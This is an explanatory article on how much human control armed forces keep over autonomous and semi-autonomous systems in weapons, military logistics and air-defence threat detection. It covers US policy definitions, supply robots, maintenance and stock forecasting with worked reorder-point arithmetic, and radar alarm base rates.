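# Human control over autonomous and semi-autonomous defence systems in logistics, threat detection and planning

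## What autonomy and human control mean in defence systems

Autonomy in a defence system is the ability of a machine or computer program to carry out a task without a person directing each step. Armed forces use it to steer supply vehicles, detect incoming drones in radar and camera data, sort intelligence about possible targets and draft plans. Human control means that a person has the information, time and authority to change what such a system does. Public argument has centred on weapons that choose and attack their own targets, which campaigners call "killer robots", but much military software only recommends a route, a repair or a target, which a person then accepts or rejects. These decision-support systems can still shape the use of force, because people act on their recommendations.

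### Autonomy belongs to a function

A drone attack on a vehicle involves flying to the area, detecting and identifying the objects there, selecting one as the target and engaging it, which means using force against it. Software can do any of these tasks and leave the rest to a person. With Ukraine's newer interceptor drones, an operator picks out the incoming drone and orders the attack, and the interceptor then steers itself to the target, according to Outlook India, which cited Ukraine's defence ministry. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). But each quadcopter could correct its flight path after losing the radio signal, rank the objects it recognised and detonate on impact.

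Calling a weapon "autonomous" means little unless the autonomous function is specified. In 2020 an official in the Pentagon's hypersonic weapons office said he wanted future missiles to use autonomy to improve the way they fly. Gregory Allen discussed the remark in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary for CSIS, a Washington research institute. He explained that autonomy in flight has no bearing on American policy for autonomous weapons, which sets the threshold at the ability to select and engage targets.

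Whether a defence system is autonomous does not depend on whether it uses artificial intelligence. Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s, can circle over an area for up to nine hours, compare the radar signals it picks up with a stored library of enemy radars, and dive on a match. It needs only conventional software to do this, and nobody approves the attack. A remotely piloted drone may have far more advanced image recognition, even though its pilot makes every decision about force.

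### Definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

In 2012, the United States became the first country to adopt a formal policy on autonomy in weapons. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), distinguishes systems by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous system designed to let the operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon malfunctions. A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage" targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has already chosen.

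Semi-autonomous weapons may find, track and identify potential targets, alert an operator to them, prioritise the chosen ones, time the shot and home in at the end, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. The class also includes "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody steers after launch. The seekers on some of these missiles lock on only in flight, so the operator's choice of target holds only if the crew launches the missile so that nothing else is likely to be in the seeker's view.

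Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends largely on how broad a target its operator may choose. The department accepts a particular formation of tanks as a "specific target group", but not a general class or type, such as one model of tank. A weapon set to attack any tank of that model selects its own targets and so counts as autonomous. Just Security describes a less clear case, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. If a drone then makes an unlawful strike, it is also uncertain whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

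The definitions are also hard to apply because an autonomous weapon is defined by what it can do, while a semi-autonomous one is defined by what its makers and users intend. Some weapons come close to fitting both. The Altius drone, from the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by itself and coordinate with other drones in a swarm. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023, according to Just Security, that an operator must still make the final decision to attack or abort. The drone has much of the capacity of an autonomous weapon, but design choices and operating procedures keep it in the semi-autonomous class, so inspecting the hardware alone would not show which kind of weapon it is.

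These definitions may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days, but no revised text appears to have been made public by early December.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same words as the Pentagon. Its definition, as Outlook India gives it, covers weapons that, once activated, "can select and apply force to targets without further human intervention". The Red Cross says that sensors pick up heat, movement, shape or speed, and the system compares the readings with a target profile that people have set in advance. The person who activates such a weapon has approved a profile but, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out, may not know which object will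 match it, or when and where.

A strike in July 2026 may be an example. A Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to Outlook India's summary, a New York Times investigation found that operators had directed the drone to the station and that its onboard software then picked the object to hit, probably propane tanks. The finding is based on recovered wreckage and the judgment of Ukrainian commanders and specialists, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it.

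Countries have not agreed on a definition, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) noted in March, but government experts settled some basic elements of one in September.

### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the public discussion uses different terms, which describe a person's place in a loop of decisions that runs from detecting a target to acting on it. A person is "in the loop" if the system cannot act until that person does something. A person is "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. People are "out of the loop" if the system acts and nobody needs to be able to intervene. The Congressional Research Service matches these terms to the directive's categories roughly as follows.

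| Category in Directive 3000.09 | Who or what selects the target | What the operator can do after activation | Loop term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Varies; with a fire-and-forget missile, possibly nothing | In the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Watch, and stop an engagement | On the loop |
| Autonomous, without supervision | The weapon | Nothing that the definition requires | Out of the loop |

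Terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" are not agreed legal categories, and they do not rank systems by degree of human control. A soldier who launches a fire-and-forget missile is in the loop but may be unable to call it back, whereas the supervisor of an on-the-loop system can halt it mid-engagement. The directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous, although people tend to speak of them as the alternative to autonomous weapons.

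The phrase "human in the loop" has led even American officers to misread Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that department policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, made a similar claim about lethal force two months later. CSIS replied that both were wrong, because the directive contained no such requirement and never used the phrase "human in the loop". The 2023 text does not use the phrase either. Pelini's mistake mattered in practice because the policy allowed the kind of autonomy he thought it forbade and exempted it from the extra senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass.

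Officials have since adopted the phrase "in the loop" with a looser meaning. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets, and Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished text. According to its report, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine describes present systems as "in the loop" because "a human initiates actions", and predicts a move to systems in which AI starts the action and a human monitors it. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". An outsider cannot tell from either usage whether the person chose the target, approved a suggestion or started a process that software then finished.

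### Human judgment and meaningful human control

Like the labels, the standards for how much a person must do are unsettled. Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a 2018 United States government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, "appropriate" is a flexible term, and the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Judgment in this sense covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A commander can make most of those decisions before launch, by choosing the area, the hours and the kind of target and by understanding how the weapon behaves.

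Many states and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which emphasises the weapon in use. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control. The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026), published after states failed in November to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Under this approach, a careful decision before launch is not enough if nobody can foresee or limit what the weapon does afterwards.

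So the two sides disagree about when a person must exercise control, as well as how much. Neither has defined its standard precisely. The United States told the United Nations in 2016 that it had left its phrase vague on purpose because the right level of judgment changes with the setting, and Just Security describes "meaningful human control" as equally ambiguous. In both cases, a standard that adjusts to each weapon gives critics little basis for objecting to any of them.

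### Information, time and authority

In practice, a person controls a defence system only if they have the information, time and authority to change the outcome, whatever the procedure calls their role. They must know what the system is about to do and on what grounds, and have some way to check this against the actual situation. They need enough time to examine the matter and act before the effect is irreversible. Their authority must include both the right to refuse and a working means of doing so.

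Official texts already include much of this test. The Department of Defense requires weapon interfaces to be readily understandable to trained operators, give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end the engagement or request further input from the operator. For AI across the national security agencies, the White House memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. Monitoring provides the information, and corrective action requires time and authority.

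The test also works when no weapon is involved. For example, software might use maps, weather, vehicle weights and reports of recent attacks to recommend a road for a supply convoy, and an officer might press a button to accept it. Directive 3000.09 would not apply, because it excludes unarmed vehicles and systems that are not weapons. The officer would plainly count as "in the loop".

An officer may have almost no control over a convoy's route even when the system needs her approval. The screen might show a route and a safety score but not that the newest report on one stretch of road is six days old, so she has no reason to object. She might have all the data but only thirty seconds for each route, because twenty arrive in ten minutes. Or she might see the danger in time, but only a colonel can reject a recommendation, and the colonel is asleep. In each case, the log will record that an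 officer approved the route. With the same approval button, she could prevent a bad decision if she also had two alternative roads, the date of every report, fifteen minutes to decide and the power to hold the trucks.

### The case for autonomy and the worry about it

Military planners argue for autonomy mainly on the grounds of speed, since a side that waits for human approval at each step could lose to one that does not. According to NDTV, the revised American targeting doctrine states that the pace of future war and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems", and that AI is expected to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it.

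On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to supply drones and robots to all the armed services. "Today we need both quality and quantity," he said, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A memo of 30 November, quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), gave the new command the task of "winning the cost exchange", or spending less on each engagement than the enemy does. Cheap drones are hard to use in large numbers if each one needs its own pilot, so Anduril advertises teams of drones under a single operator.

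Advocates also argue that machines keep soldiers out of danger. The Straits Times cites an estimate that drones account for about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, and notes that they reduce the risk to aircrews. But the estimate covers drones in general, and remotely piloted drones protect aircrews as well as autonomous ones do, so this evidence supports using uncrewed aircraft more than it supports making them autonomous.

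Jamming is a stronger reason for autonomy. A remotely piloted drone may be useless when an enemy blocks its radio link, and the Congressional Research Service gives operation without communications as the expected benefit of autonomous weapons. But a drone that loses its link can still navigate by camera to a target that a person chose before launch, so jamming by itself justifies only autonomous flight and homing. Autonomous target selection becomes necessary only if the target moves, hides or is still unknown when the drone takes off.

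The United States government also argues that automated identification and engagement can spare civilians by making strikes more accurate. Critics answer that accuracy is not enough, because the law of war requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, weigh the expected harm to civilians and take precautions. For example, a vehicle can match a target profile perfectly while a family is walking up to it. The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make such assessments and asks who would be responsible for a wrong one. Better sensors may reduce misidentification, but they do not resolve that question.

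The main worry, though, is that armed forces may keep a person in the procedure who can no longer affect the result. This applies to recommendation software as much as to weapons, and it grows out of the advantages that armed forces seek. Faster systems leave a person less time to object. An operator with fifty drones knows less about each than an operator with one. Jamming makes autonomy attractive, but it also cuts the link through which someone could correct a mistake. The new targeting doctrine's drafters saw part of this danger. According to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the Bloomberg report, they warned the military against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. They also called for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which the doctrine does not supply.

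The Pentagon says that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Officials could say this about both the convoy officer with fifteen minutes and the one with thirty seconds. Outsiders can seldom check which case applies. A News observes that public information does not always show how far people took part in a particular attack.

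## Logistics: supply vehicles, maintenance forecasts and stock decisions

Military logistics is the work of moving, storing and repairing what armed forces need, and of carrying the wounded to treatment. It uses autonomy in two ways. Some machines drive or fly loads to their destination, and people soon notice when one crashes. Other systems are programs that forecast which parts will fail or run short, then recommend or place an order. A mistake by one of these programs may go unnoticed for months, until a unit needs a part that is out of stock.

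### How supply vehicles find their way

The simplest self-driving supply trucks follow a lead truck driven by a crew. The lead truck radios its position to the trucks behind, and each one steers along that trail of points, using cameras, radar or laser sensors to keep its distance and stop for obstacles. The crew chooses the road, judges whether a bridge will hold and can halt the column. According to New Atlas' *US Army backs stealthy robotic trucks to transform military logistics*, self-driving trucks have existed for more than 20 years, but mostly in convoys that small crews oversee.

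A truck without a leader has to work out its own position and path. On a mapped road, it can compare satellite positioning and sensor readings with the map. Off the road, its software must tell tall grass from a tree stump, and a puddle from a flooded crater. After a software assessment in 2024, Major General Glenn Dean, who then ran the Army's ground combat vehicle programmes, said industry was "nowhere near where people think" in off-road autonomy (Military Times, *Army picks 3 startups to fast-track self-driving squad vehicle*, 2025). Even that assessment had used trails and rough roads rather than open country. A co-founder of Overland AI, one of the three startups, said in the same article that vehicles in such terrain cannot rely on satellite positioning, maps or good communications.

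Cargo drones have an easier task than ground vehicles because there are fewer obstacles in the air. An operator typically enters a route and a landing point, and an autopilot flies the route using satellite positioning and motion sensors. Landing is harder, so larger uncrewed helicopters also carry sensors to avoid obstacles and check the ground. A person decides what the drone carries and where it goes, and can usually order it to turn back while the radio link lasts.

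Most of the ground robots at the front in Ukraine work much like remote-controlled cars. A driver watches video from the robot and steers it over a radio or satellite link, at a distance that keeps the driver out of danger. Software may help to hold a course, but the driver does most of the navigating. The Ukrainian defence ministry also reports a continuing need for trained operators of unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs) in *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026).

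### Army trucks and Marine Corps drones

The United States Army is still at the prototype stage with self-driving supply trucks. Its main truck programme, the Autonomous Transport Vehicle System, adds self-driving equipment to a heavy cargo truck called the Palletized Load System. The Army has chosen Carnegie Robotics to supply the equipment and wants a unit to have prototypes by mid-fiscal 2027, or about spring 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*. Defense Daily's *Army To Pick Autonomy Provider For PLS Trucks This Summer* had given a date roughly half a year later, in early fiscal 2028.

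The Army's second effort, Project Sustainment, covers the last stretch to the troops. One of its contractors, American Rheinmetall, has two years to deliver four hybrid-powered vehicles that soldiers will direct by voice, according to Truck News' *American Rheinmetall taps Harbinger platform for Army autonomous logistics vehicles*. With voice control, the soldier's main decision comes at the start of the trip, so the vehicle should repeat the destination before it moves. In October, Shephard Media's *AUSA 2026* (2026) called the project the largest opportunity in a market with few concrete ones.

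Army bases are an easier setting for self-driving vehicles. In November 2026 five teams began testing self-driving cars and vans at Fort Benning in Georgia, part of an effort worth up to $30 million to automate a fleet of more than 150,000 ordinary vehicles. According to El Cronista's *Robotaxis could be coming to US Army bases*, human drivers first map the approved routes, which leave out the airfield and the ammunition supply points, and a safety driver rides in each vehicle during the tests. The Army therefore sets most of the limits before a vehicle drives itself.

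The Marine Corps wants aircraft to carry supplies between ships and small, scattered units. In March 2026 it flew the TRV-150C resupply drone from an amphibious ship for two weeks. *Marines Conduct Cargo UAS Shipboard Testing* (Department of War, 2026) describes the flights as a proof of concept and does not give the number of drones in service. *US Navy seeks fuel-powered or hybrid drone for Marine Corps resupply* (Chang, 2026) reports that the next model must carry 100 pounds for 40 nautical miles and return without refuelling. Companies will demonstrate their candidates in Alabama in January and February 2027.

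A much larger aircraft, the Aerial Logistics Connector, is due for a trial with a Marine regiment in the Pacific in 2027, involving at least two helicopters that can fly with or without a pilot. The officer in charge of the concept said they would "very likely" not be completely autonomous by then, according to Military Times' *Pacific Marines will be first to test-drive new pilot-optional helicopter* (2026). The Marines' aviation branch would own these aircraft, while ground units would own a similar helicopter from a separate programme. A ground commander who needed to redirect a delivery could therefore give orders to his own unit's helicopter, but would have to ask the aviation branch to redirect a Connector.

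### Ukraine's supply and evacuation robots

Ukraine uses supply robots on a large scale because Russian drones have made the roads near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles. The defence ministry counted 7,511 ground-robot missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August (*112,000 missions since start of year*, 2026). In October there were 31,398, or about 1,000 a day (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, 2026). The number of units using the robots rose from 117 to 230 between January and early June (*UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions*, 2026). A robot typically carries 200 to 300 kilograms. By mid-year the ministry had contracted for more than 22,000 robots, nearly twice the total for 2025.

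These counts show that the robots are heavily used, but they don't measure reliability. According to the Kyiv Independent, units log each successful mission and earn points that they can spend on equipment. A tally of successes does not show how many robots Russian drones destroyed on the way. The points also give units a reason to log as many missions as they can, although UA.News' *For the first time, the Defense Forces' ground units carried out more* reports that specialists from Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, verify the entries.

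Artan, a unit of Ukraine's military intelligence service, said that in the summer of 2026 its robots rescued 45 troops, delivered more than 41 tonnes of supplies and travelled 4,258 kilometres. At 200 to 300 kilograms a load, 41 tonnes would take between about 140 and 205 trips. *The machines taking the bullets* (London Business News, 2026) points out that Artan did not disclose how many robots it used or how many journeys they made. Outsiders therefore cannot work out how often a robot reached its destination.

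Carrying casualties is harder than carrying cargo because a bleeding soldier may die if the vehicle has to wait in a ditch until dark, and no medic is on board. The remote driver has to consider the patient's condition when choosing between a short, exposed route and a longer, covered one, and therefore needs a medic on the radio as well as video. The United States Army plans a medium-sized robot to carry both cargo and casualties, according to Shephard Media's *US Army moves towards calls for bids for medium UGV* (2026).

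Some Ukrainian ground robots also lay mines and carry out strikes. An American supply robot might come under Directive 3000.09 once soldiers mounted a gun on it, even if the driving software stayed the same.

### From sensor to repair

Predictive maintenance means replacing a part when there is evidence that it will soon fail, instead of waiting for a breakdown or following a fixed schedule. *Military Readiness* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, gives the example of a tyre. A fixed schedule might require replacing it every 30,000 miles or three years, whatever its condition. A predictive system combines sensor readings with records of earlier tyres to find the best date to replace it.

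A maintenance forecast begins with a sensor that records vibration, heat or pressure. A technician copies the data off the machine, or a network transmits it, and an algorithm compares the readings with those that preceded earlier failures. If the readings are similar, the software issues an instruction, such as to inspect a gearbox. A mechanic decides whether to act on it, and the supply system has to provide the part. On one Apache attack helicopter, sensors detected a fault in a nose gearbox that might have failed within a few hours. An Army commander said the early warning may have saved two lives and the aircraft.

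Any of these steps can fail. Army units told GAO that they had too few portable computers to copy data off their vehicles. Navy ships had too little bandwidth to send their data ashore, even as the Navy increased some sensor readings from one an hour to one a second. The Air Force had no spare parts for predictive maintenance on its KC-135 tankers.

In the Navy's first shipboard trial of maintenance forecasts, the crew did not act on the prompts, partly because some of the algorithms were wrong. The Navy then corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, who acted on more prompts in a second trial. The crew had exercised human control in the first trial, since they could inspect the machinery and had reason to doubt the advice. The increase is encouraging, but a crew that has learned to trust its software may also act on a bad prompt.

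GAO concluded in 2022 that progress had been slow. The Pentagon had issued its first policy on predictive maintenance in 2002, but 20 years later the services were still running pilot projects and did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2022), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, had run into the same problem that June. It set out to check whether predictive maintenance met its goals for cost and availability, but had to change the question because the services had not fully adopted the practice.

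The services reported large gains. The Army credited predictive maintenance with avoiding $215 million in costs on Black Hawk helicopters over six years, and the Marine Corps said it had cut the time its amphibious assault vehicles were out of action by 32 per cent. But the examples came from limited experience, and most services had no measure that could separate the effect of the forecasts from that of other causes.

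That weakness has largely persisted. Of the 16 recommendations that GAO made in 2022, the services had carried out nine by January 2026. Six of the seven still open concern measuring or monitoring results. The Army, the Marine Corps and the Air Force have each put someone in charge of predictive maintenance, but only the Navy has satisfied GAO that it measures and reports whether predictive maintenance works. This matters to mechanics, who cannot judge a maintenance prompt well without knowing how often similar prompts have been right.

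The Air Force already uses forecasting software on engines for the T-38 trainer and the C-130 transport. But most of its AI work on maintenance still consisted of experiments or market research in the summer of 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment* (2026). Brigadier General William Ottati, who manages its transport and tanker programmes, said he was asking vendors where their data came from because bad data would produce bad answers.

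Better forecasts would not solve the whole problem. In May, a GAO director said that the share of weapon systems fit for their missions had declined amid repair delays and shortages of parts and trained staff (Luckenbaugh, 2026, *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges*). A Pentagon official on the same panel said AI was helping to find parts, but the department lacked people to install them. In the Army's latest pilot project, soldiers who do repairs can use software to look up references and record faults, which their supervisors then vet (Lawrence, 2026, *Army pilots AI-backed maintenance program to digitize manuals, streamline repairs*).

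### From forecast to order

Most of the consumable spare parts come from the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which also buys and stores clothing, fuel and medical supplies for the American armed forces. Its planners forecast what units will order, estimate how long suppliers will take and buy enough stock to meet demand until deliveries arrive. In *Transforming defense logistics planning*, an article on the agency's website, Bella (2026) reports that about 60 per cent of items have adequate plans, while 20 per cent have too much stock for the demand and 20 per cent too little. A forecast that simply repeats past demand is 50 per cent accurate, three percentage points better than the agency's published forecast.

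Forecasting demand is unusually hard. Of the agency's five million items, 80 per cent average no orders in a year, and suppliers take more than six months to deliver 70 per cent of the items it stocks. Large orders also hide steady use. If Army units draw ten of some part every week but the Army orders 130 at a time, the agency sees a spike each quarter. When the Army shared its internal consumption data for the Bradley fighting vehicle, simulated forecasts improved by 8 per cent for fast-moving items but did not improve for almost 80 per cent of items.

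In March 2025 the agency revised 165,000 supplier lead times, the waits between order and delivery, on the recommendation of a machine-learning model trained on ten years of purchases. It expects the model to cut the error in these estimates by 32 days. Bella recalls exceptions to the model's recommendations and "countless late night phone calls", and says people were slow to trust a model whose reasoning they could not easily reconstruct. Checking every change for one minute would have taken 2,750 hours, so staff could realistically control the result only by debating the model as a whole and holding back the changes they distrusted.

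### A worked example: the reorder point

A lead time looks like a clerical detail, but it helps to determine when software places an order. A standard textbook formula sets the reorder point, the stock level that triggers a new purchase:

reorder point = mean daily demand × lead time + z × standard deviation of daily demand × √lead time

The first part is what a unit expects to use while it waits for delivery. The rest is safety stock, a reserve for days of higher use. The standard deviation measures how much demand varies from day to day, and z sets the level of caution. A z of 1.645 gives enough stock in 95 per cent of waits if demand follows a bell curve and the lead time is correct. The formula uses the square root of the lead time because busy and quiet days partly cancel out when each day's demand is independent of the others.

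Suppose a unit uses 40 batteries a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and delivery takes nine days. The software orders more when stock falls to the reorder point, which is 40 × 9 + 1.645 × 10 × 3, or about 409 batteries.

If an offensive begins that day and doubles demand to 80, the stock will last about five days instead of nine, and the unit will spend nearly four days without batteries while it waits for the order. Making the formula more cautious by raising z to 3 hardly helps, because the resulting 450 batteries would last less than six days. The safety stock covers only ordinary variation around an average of 40 a day, and an offensive raises that average.

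A planner who knows about the offensive can prevent the shortage by entering 80 instead of 40, which raises the reorder point to about 769. But she must do this at least nine days ahead, and commanders may withhold the plan from supply staff to keep it secret. The software cannot predict an attack from past demand if nothing like it has happened before.

A wrong lead time can cause a shortage even when there is no offensive. If a model cuts the estimated lead time from nine days to six when delivery still takes nine, the reorder point falls to about 280. At the normal rate of 40 a day, that stock runs out after seven days, two days before the delivery arrives. The software would have followed its settings, and nobody would have decided to let the unit run short.

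Longer lead times make the problem worse. With the same demand but a lead time of 180 days, the reorder point is about 7,420 batteries. If demand then doubles, that stock runs out after 93 days, and the unit has none for almost three months. The DLA's chief information officer said in MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) that some weapon parts take two to five years to buy, produce and deliver.

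### AI agents in military supply

Armed forces have begun to give parts of this work to AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps without a person prompting each one. Konkel (2026) reports in *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* that nearly 200 such bots were running autonomously at the agency in September 2026. It is hard to tell from this count how much authority the bots have, since a bot that tidies records and a bot that commits money would each count as one. The agency was automating orders before it had agents. Briefly's *AI enhances Defense Logistics Agency's end-to-end operations, CIO says*, a second-hand summary, reports about 10,000 automated contract orders a day.

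Other agents only draft or review documents. Since April 2026, an Army contracting brigade at Fort Hood in Texas has used one to help write market research reports, another to draft descriptions of the work a contractor must do, and a third to review those descriptions, according to Mission and Installation Contracting Command's *418th Contracting Support Brigade using AI to streamline contract support* (2026). Contract specialists remain responsible for the purchase. But the drafting and reviewing agents run on the same Pentagon platform, so they could share an error, and specialists may miss it if they mistake a clean review for an independent check.

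Hlad's *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?* (2026) reports that the Marines are testing a "logistics decision engine" for the whole Pacific. The Army has a system that lets commanders project the readiness of individual units from data on supplies, repair parts and industrial capacity, according to DVIDS's *How Army Sustainment is shaping the future battlefield* (2026). Such software can influence which units receive scarce supplies.

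### How much control logistics needs

Logistics software gets lighter oversight than weapons for understandable reasons. It applies no force, so it falls outside Directive 3000.09. Many of its mistakes are reversible, since a clerk can cancel an order or send surplus boots to another depot. The number of transactions also makes individual approval impractical. Reviewing 10,000 orders a day at one minute each would take more than 20 full-time staff, and most of them would soon be approving orders without reading them.

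Human input does not always improve a forecast. The armed services send the DLA predictions of their needs, but according to Bella, these add value to only 25 per cent of the agency's statistical forecasts. Requiring a person to review every forecast could therefore slow supply without making the forecasts more accurate.

But these arguments apply best to routine goods that are plentiful. GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Using AI to Protect Supply Chains* quotes the head of the DLA as saying in February 2026, "You cannot be lethal without logistics." If he is right, some supply decisions determine who can fight, and the software's inability to fire weapons is a poor reason to leave those decisions unsupervised.

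Two battalions might each need 400 batteries when the depot has 600. Software divides them according to last month's use. One battalion was fighting and used three times as many as the other, so it gets 450. The other, which was resting because it is due to lead the next attack, gets 150. An officer who approves this allocation has in effect decided that the attack cannot go ahead as planned. To control that decision, she needs to see both requests, the rule used to divide the stock and what each battalion will be unable to do.

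People may have more control over a supply system by setting its priorities openly and reviewing them as the war changes than by approving each order. Bella describes a forecasting model whose users could adjust the weight given to different characteristics of an item, which in theory would let the agency plan around particular weapon systems. The Pentagon's Monument tool estimates which parts would most improve equipment readiness. Whoever chooses the weights in such systems decides whether a fighter's spare parts come before an ambulance's.

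Evacuation raises the same question about people. Suppose a robot can carry only one of three wounded soldiers at a time. Software could send it to the soldier who has waited longest, the one most likely to die without treatment or the one most likely to return to duty, and these may be three different people. The Ukrainian accounts describe robots as transport and mention no software that chooses the patient. Yet a dispatch program could largely determine who is evacuated first without using any medical data. If it favours trips the robot is likely to survive, casualties in the most dangerous positions will wait longest. A medic or commander would need to know this and be able to redirect the robot at once.

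A reasonable approach is to leave routine orders automatic and require a person's decision when there isn't enough stock for everyone, when a unit cannot fight without the item, when a life depends on which delivery goes first, or when the figures change sharply. Even then, if one order in a hundred needed a decision, the DLA's staff would have about 100 cases a day, and they would need enough time and background information on each one to realistically be able to refuse it.

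False data can defeat this arrangement, because a record an enemy has altered may look normal. In the battery example, suppose a hacker changes the stock record to 500 when only 100 batteries are on the shelf. The software places no order and alerts no one, because 500 is above the reorder point of 409, but the real stock lasts only two and a half days. An enemy could also invent demand to draw trucks and ammunition to the wrong place. A planning program that used either false record would carry the error into other decisions.

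Efforts to improve military data could make such an attack more damaging. According to MeriTalk, the DLA wants to replace many inconsistent systems with a single authoritative source. This should remove honest mistakes, but also the disagreements between records that might expose a false one. Asking an officer to approve the stock figure would add little protection if her screen drew on the same database. She would need evidence that the attacker could not change at the same time, such as a delivery receipt held by the supplier, a call to the unit or a surprise count of the batteries on the shelf.

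## Threat detection and air defence

Air defence means finding incoming aircraft, missiles and drones and stopping them before they arrive. An air-defence crew may have only a minute to resolve a doubt about its radar picture, while a supply officer usually has time to check a doubtful stock figure. If the crew wrongly holds fire, a missile may hit the people it protects, and if it wrongly fires, it may destroy a friendly jet or an airliner.

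### From radar echo to interception

A radar at a military base detects an approaching drone by sending out a pulse of radio waves and measuring the time until an echo returns. An echo that arrives after 67 millionths of a second comes from an object about 10 kilometres away. Birds, rain and hills also return echoes, so the software ignores signals below a set strength. Raising this threshold filters out more birds but also makes the radar more likely to miss small drones. Cameras, microphones and radio receivers can help, but receivers work by picking up the radio link between a drone and its pilot, which a drone that flies itself may not have.

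A single radar echo gives only an object's position at one moment. The software joins successive echoes into a numbered track, a running record of one object's position, speed and course. If the radar scans every two seconds, a drone flying at 50 metres a second moves 100 metres between scans, and the software must work out which new echo belongs to which existing track. It may swap the tracks of two objects whose paths cross. An object that disappears behind a hill may come back under a new number, so an operator who asks about the old number gets no answer or information about the wrong aircraft.

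The software then classifies the object by comparing its speed, height and movement with stored profiles of aircraft, missiles and drones. The defender uses identification friend or foe (IFF) to find out whose it is. The defender transmits a coded question, and a transponder on the aircraft transmits a coded reply. A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may have failed, the defender may not have the right codes, or the object may be a civilian aircraft without a military transponder.

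The system then ranks the objects by danger, based on how soon each will arrive and what it could hit. A drone that will reach a fuel store in two minutes ranks above a faster one that will pass five kilometres to the side. The system predicts each object's path by extending its current course, so an airliner descending towards a runway beside the base may appear for a while to be diving at the base.

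By the time the operator gets an alert, she can no longer see most of the uncertainty behind it. Her screen may show the word "hostile" and a countdown, but not that the label is based on a loose match in speed and a missing IFF reply. She has a chance of catching a mistake if one key brings up that evidence, but if she has to find it on another screen, she probably won't look in time.

A crew can try to stop a drone by jamming its radio link or by using a gun, missile, laser or interceptor drone. Jamming does little against a drone that navigates by camera, and it can disrupt other radio users nearby. Bullets and missiles that miss can cause damage where they land. After each attempt, someone must check whether the drone has been destroyed. If it has not, the crew must try again with less time left.

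### Why most alarms can be false

How far an operator should trust an alarm depends on the base rate, the proportion of everything the system examines that is a real threat. If 1 track in 10,000 is hostile, and the detector catches 99 per cent of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest, only about 1 alarm in 11 will be real.

In a million tracks, 100 are hostile and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the other 999,900, or about 1,000. The operator therefore gets about 1,099 alarms, of which 99 are real:

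99 ÷ 1,099 ≈ 9 per cent

Ten of every eleven alarms are false because threats are rare, even though the detector makes very few mistakes. When threats are more common, a much smaller share of the same detector's alarms are false.

| Share of tracks that are hostile | Real alarms per million tracks | False alarms per million tracks | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
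| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 99,000 | 900 | 99% |

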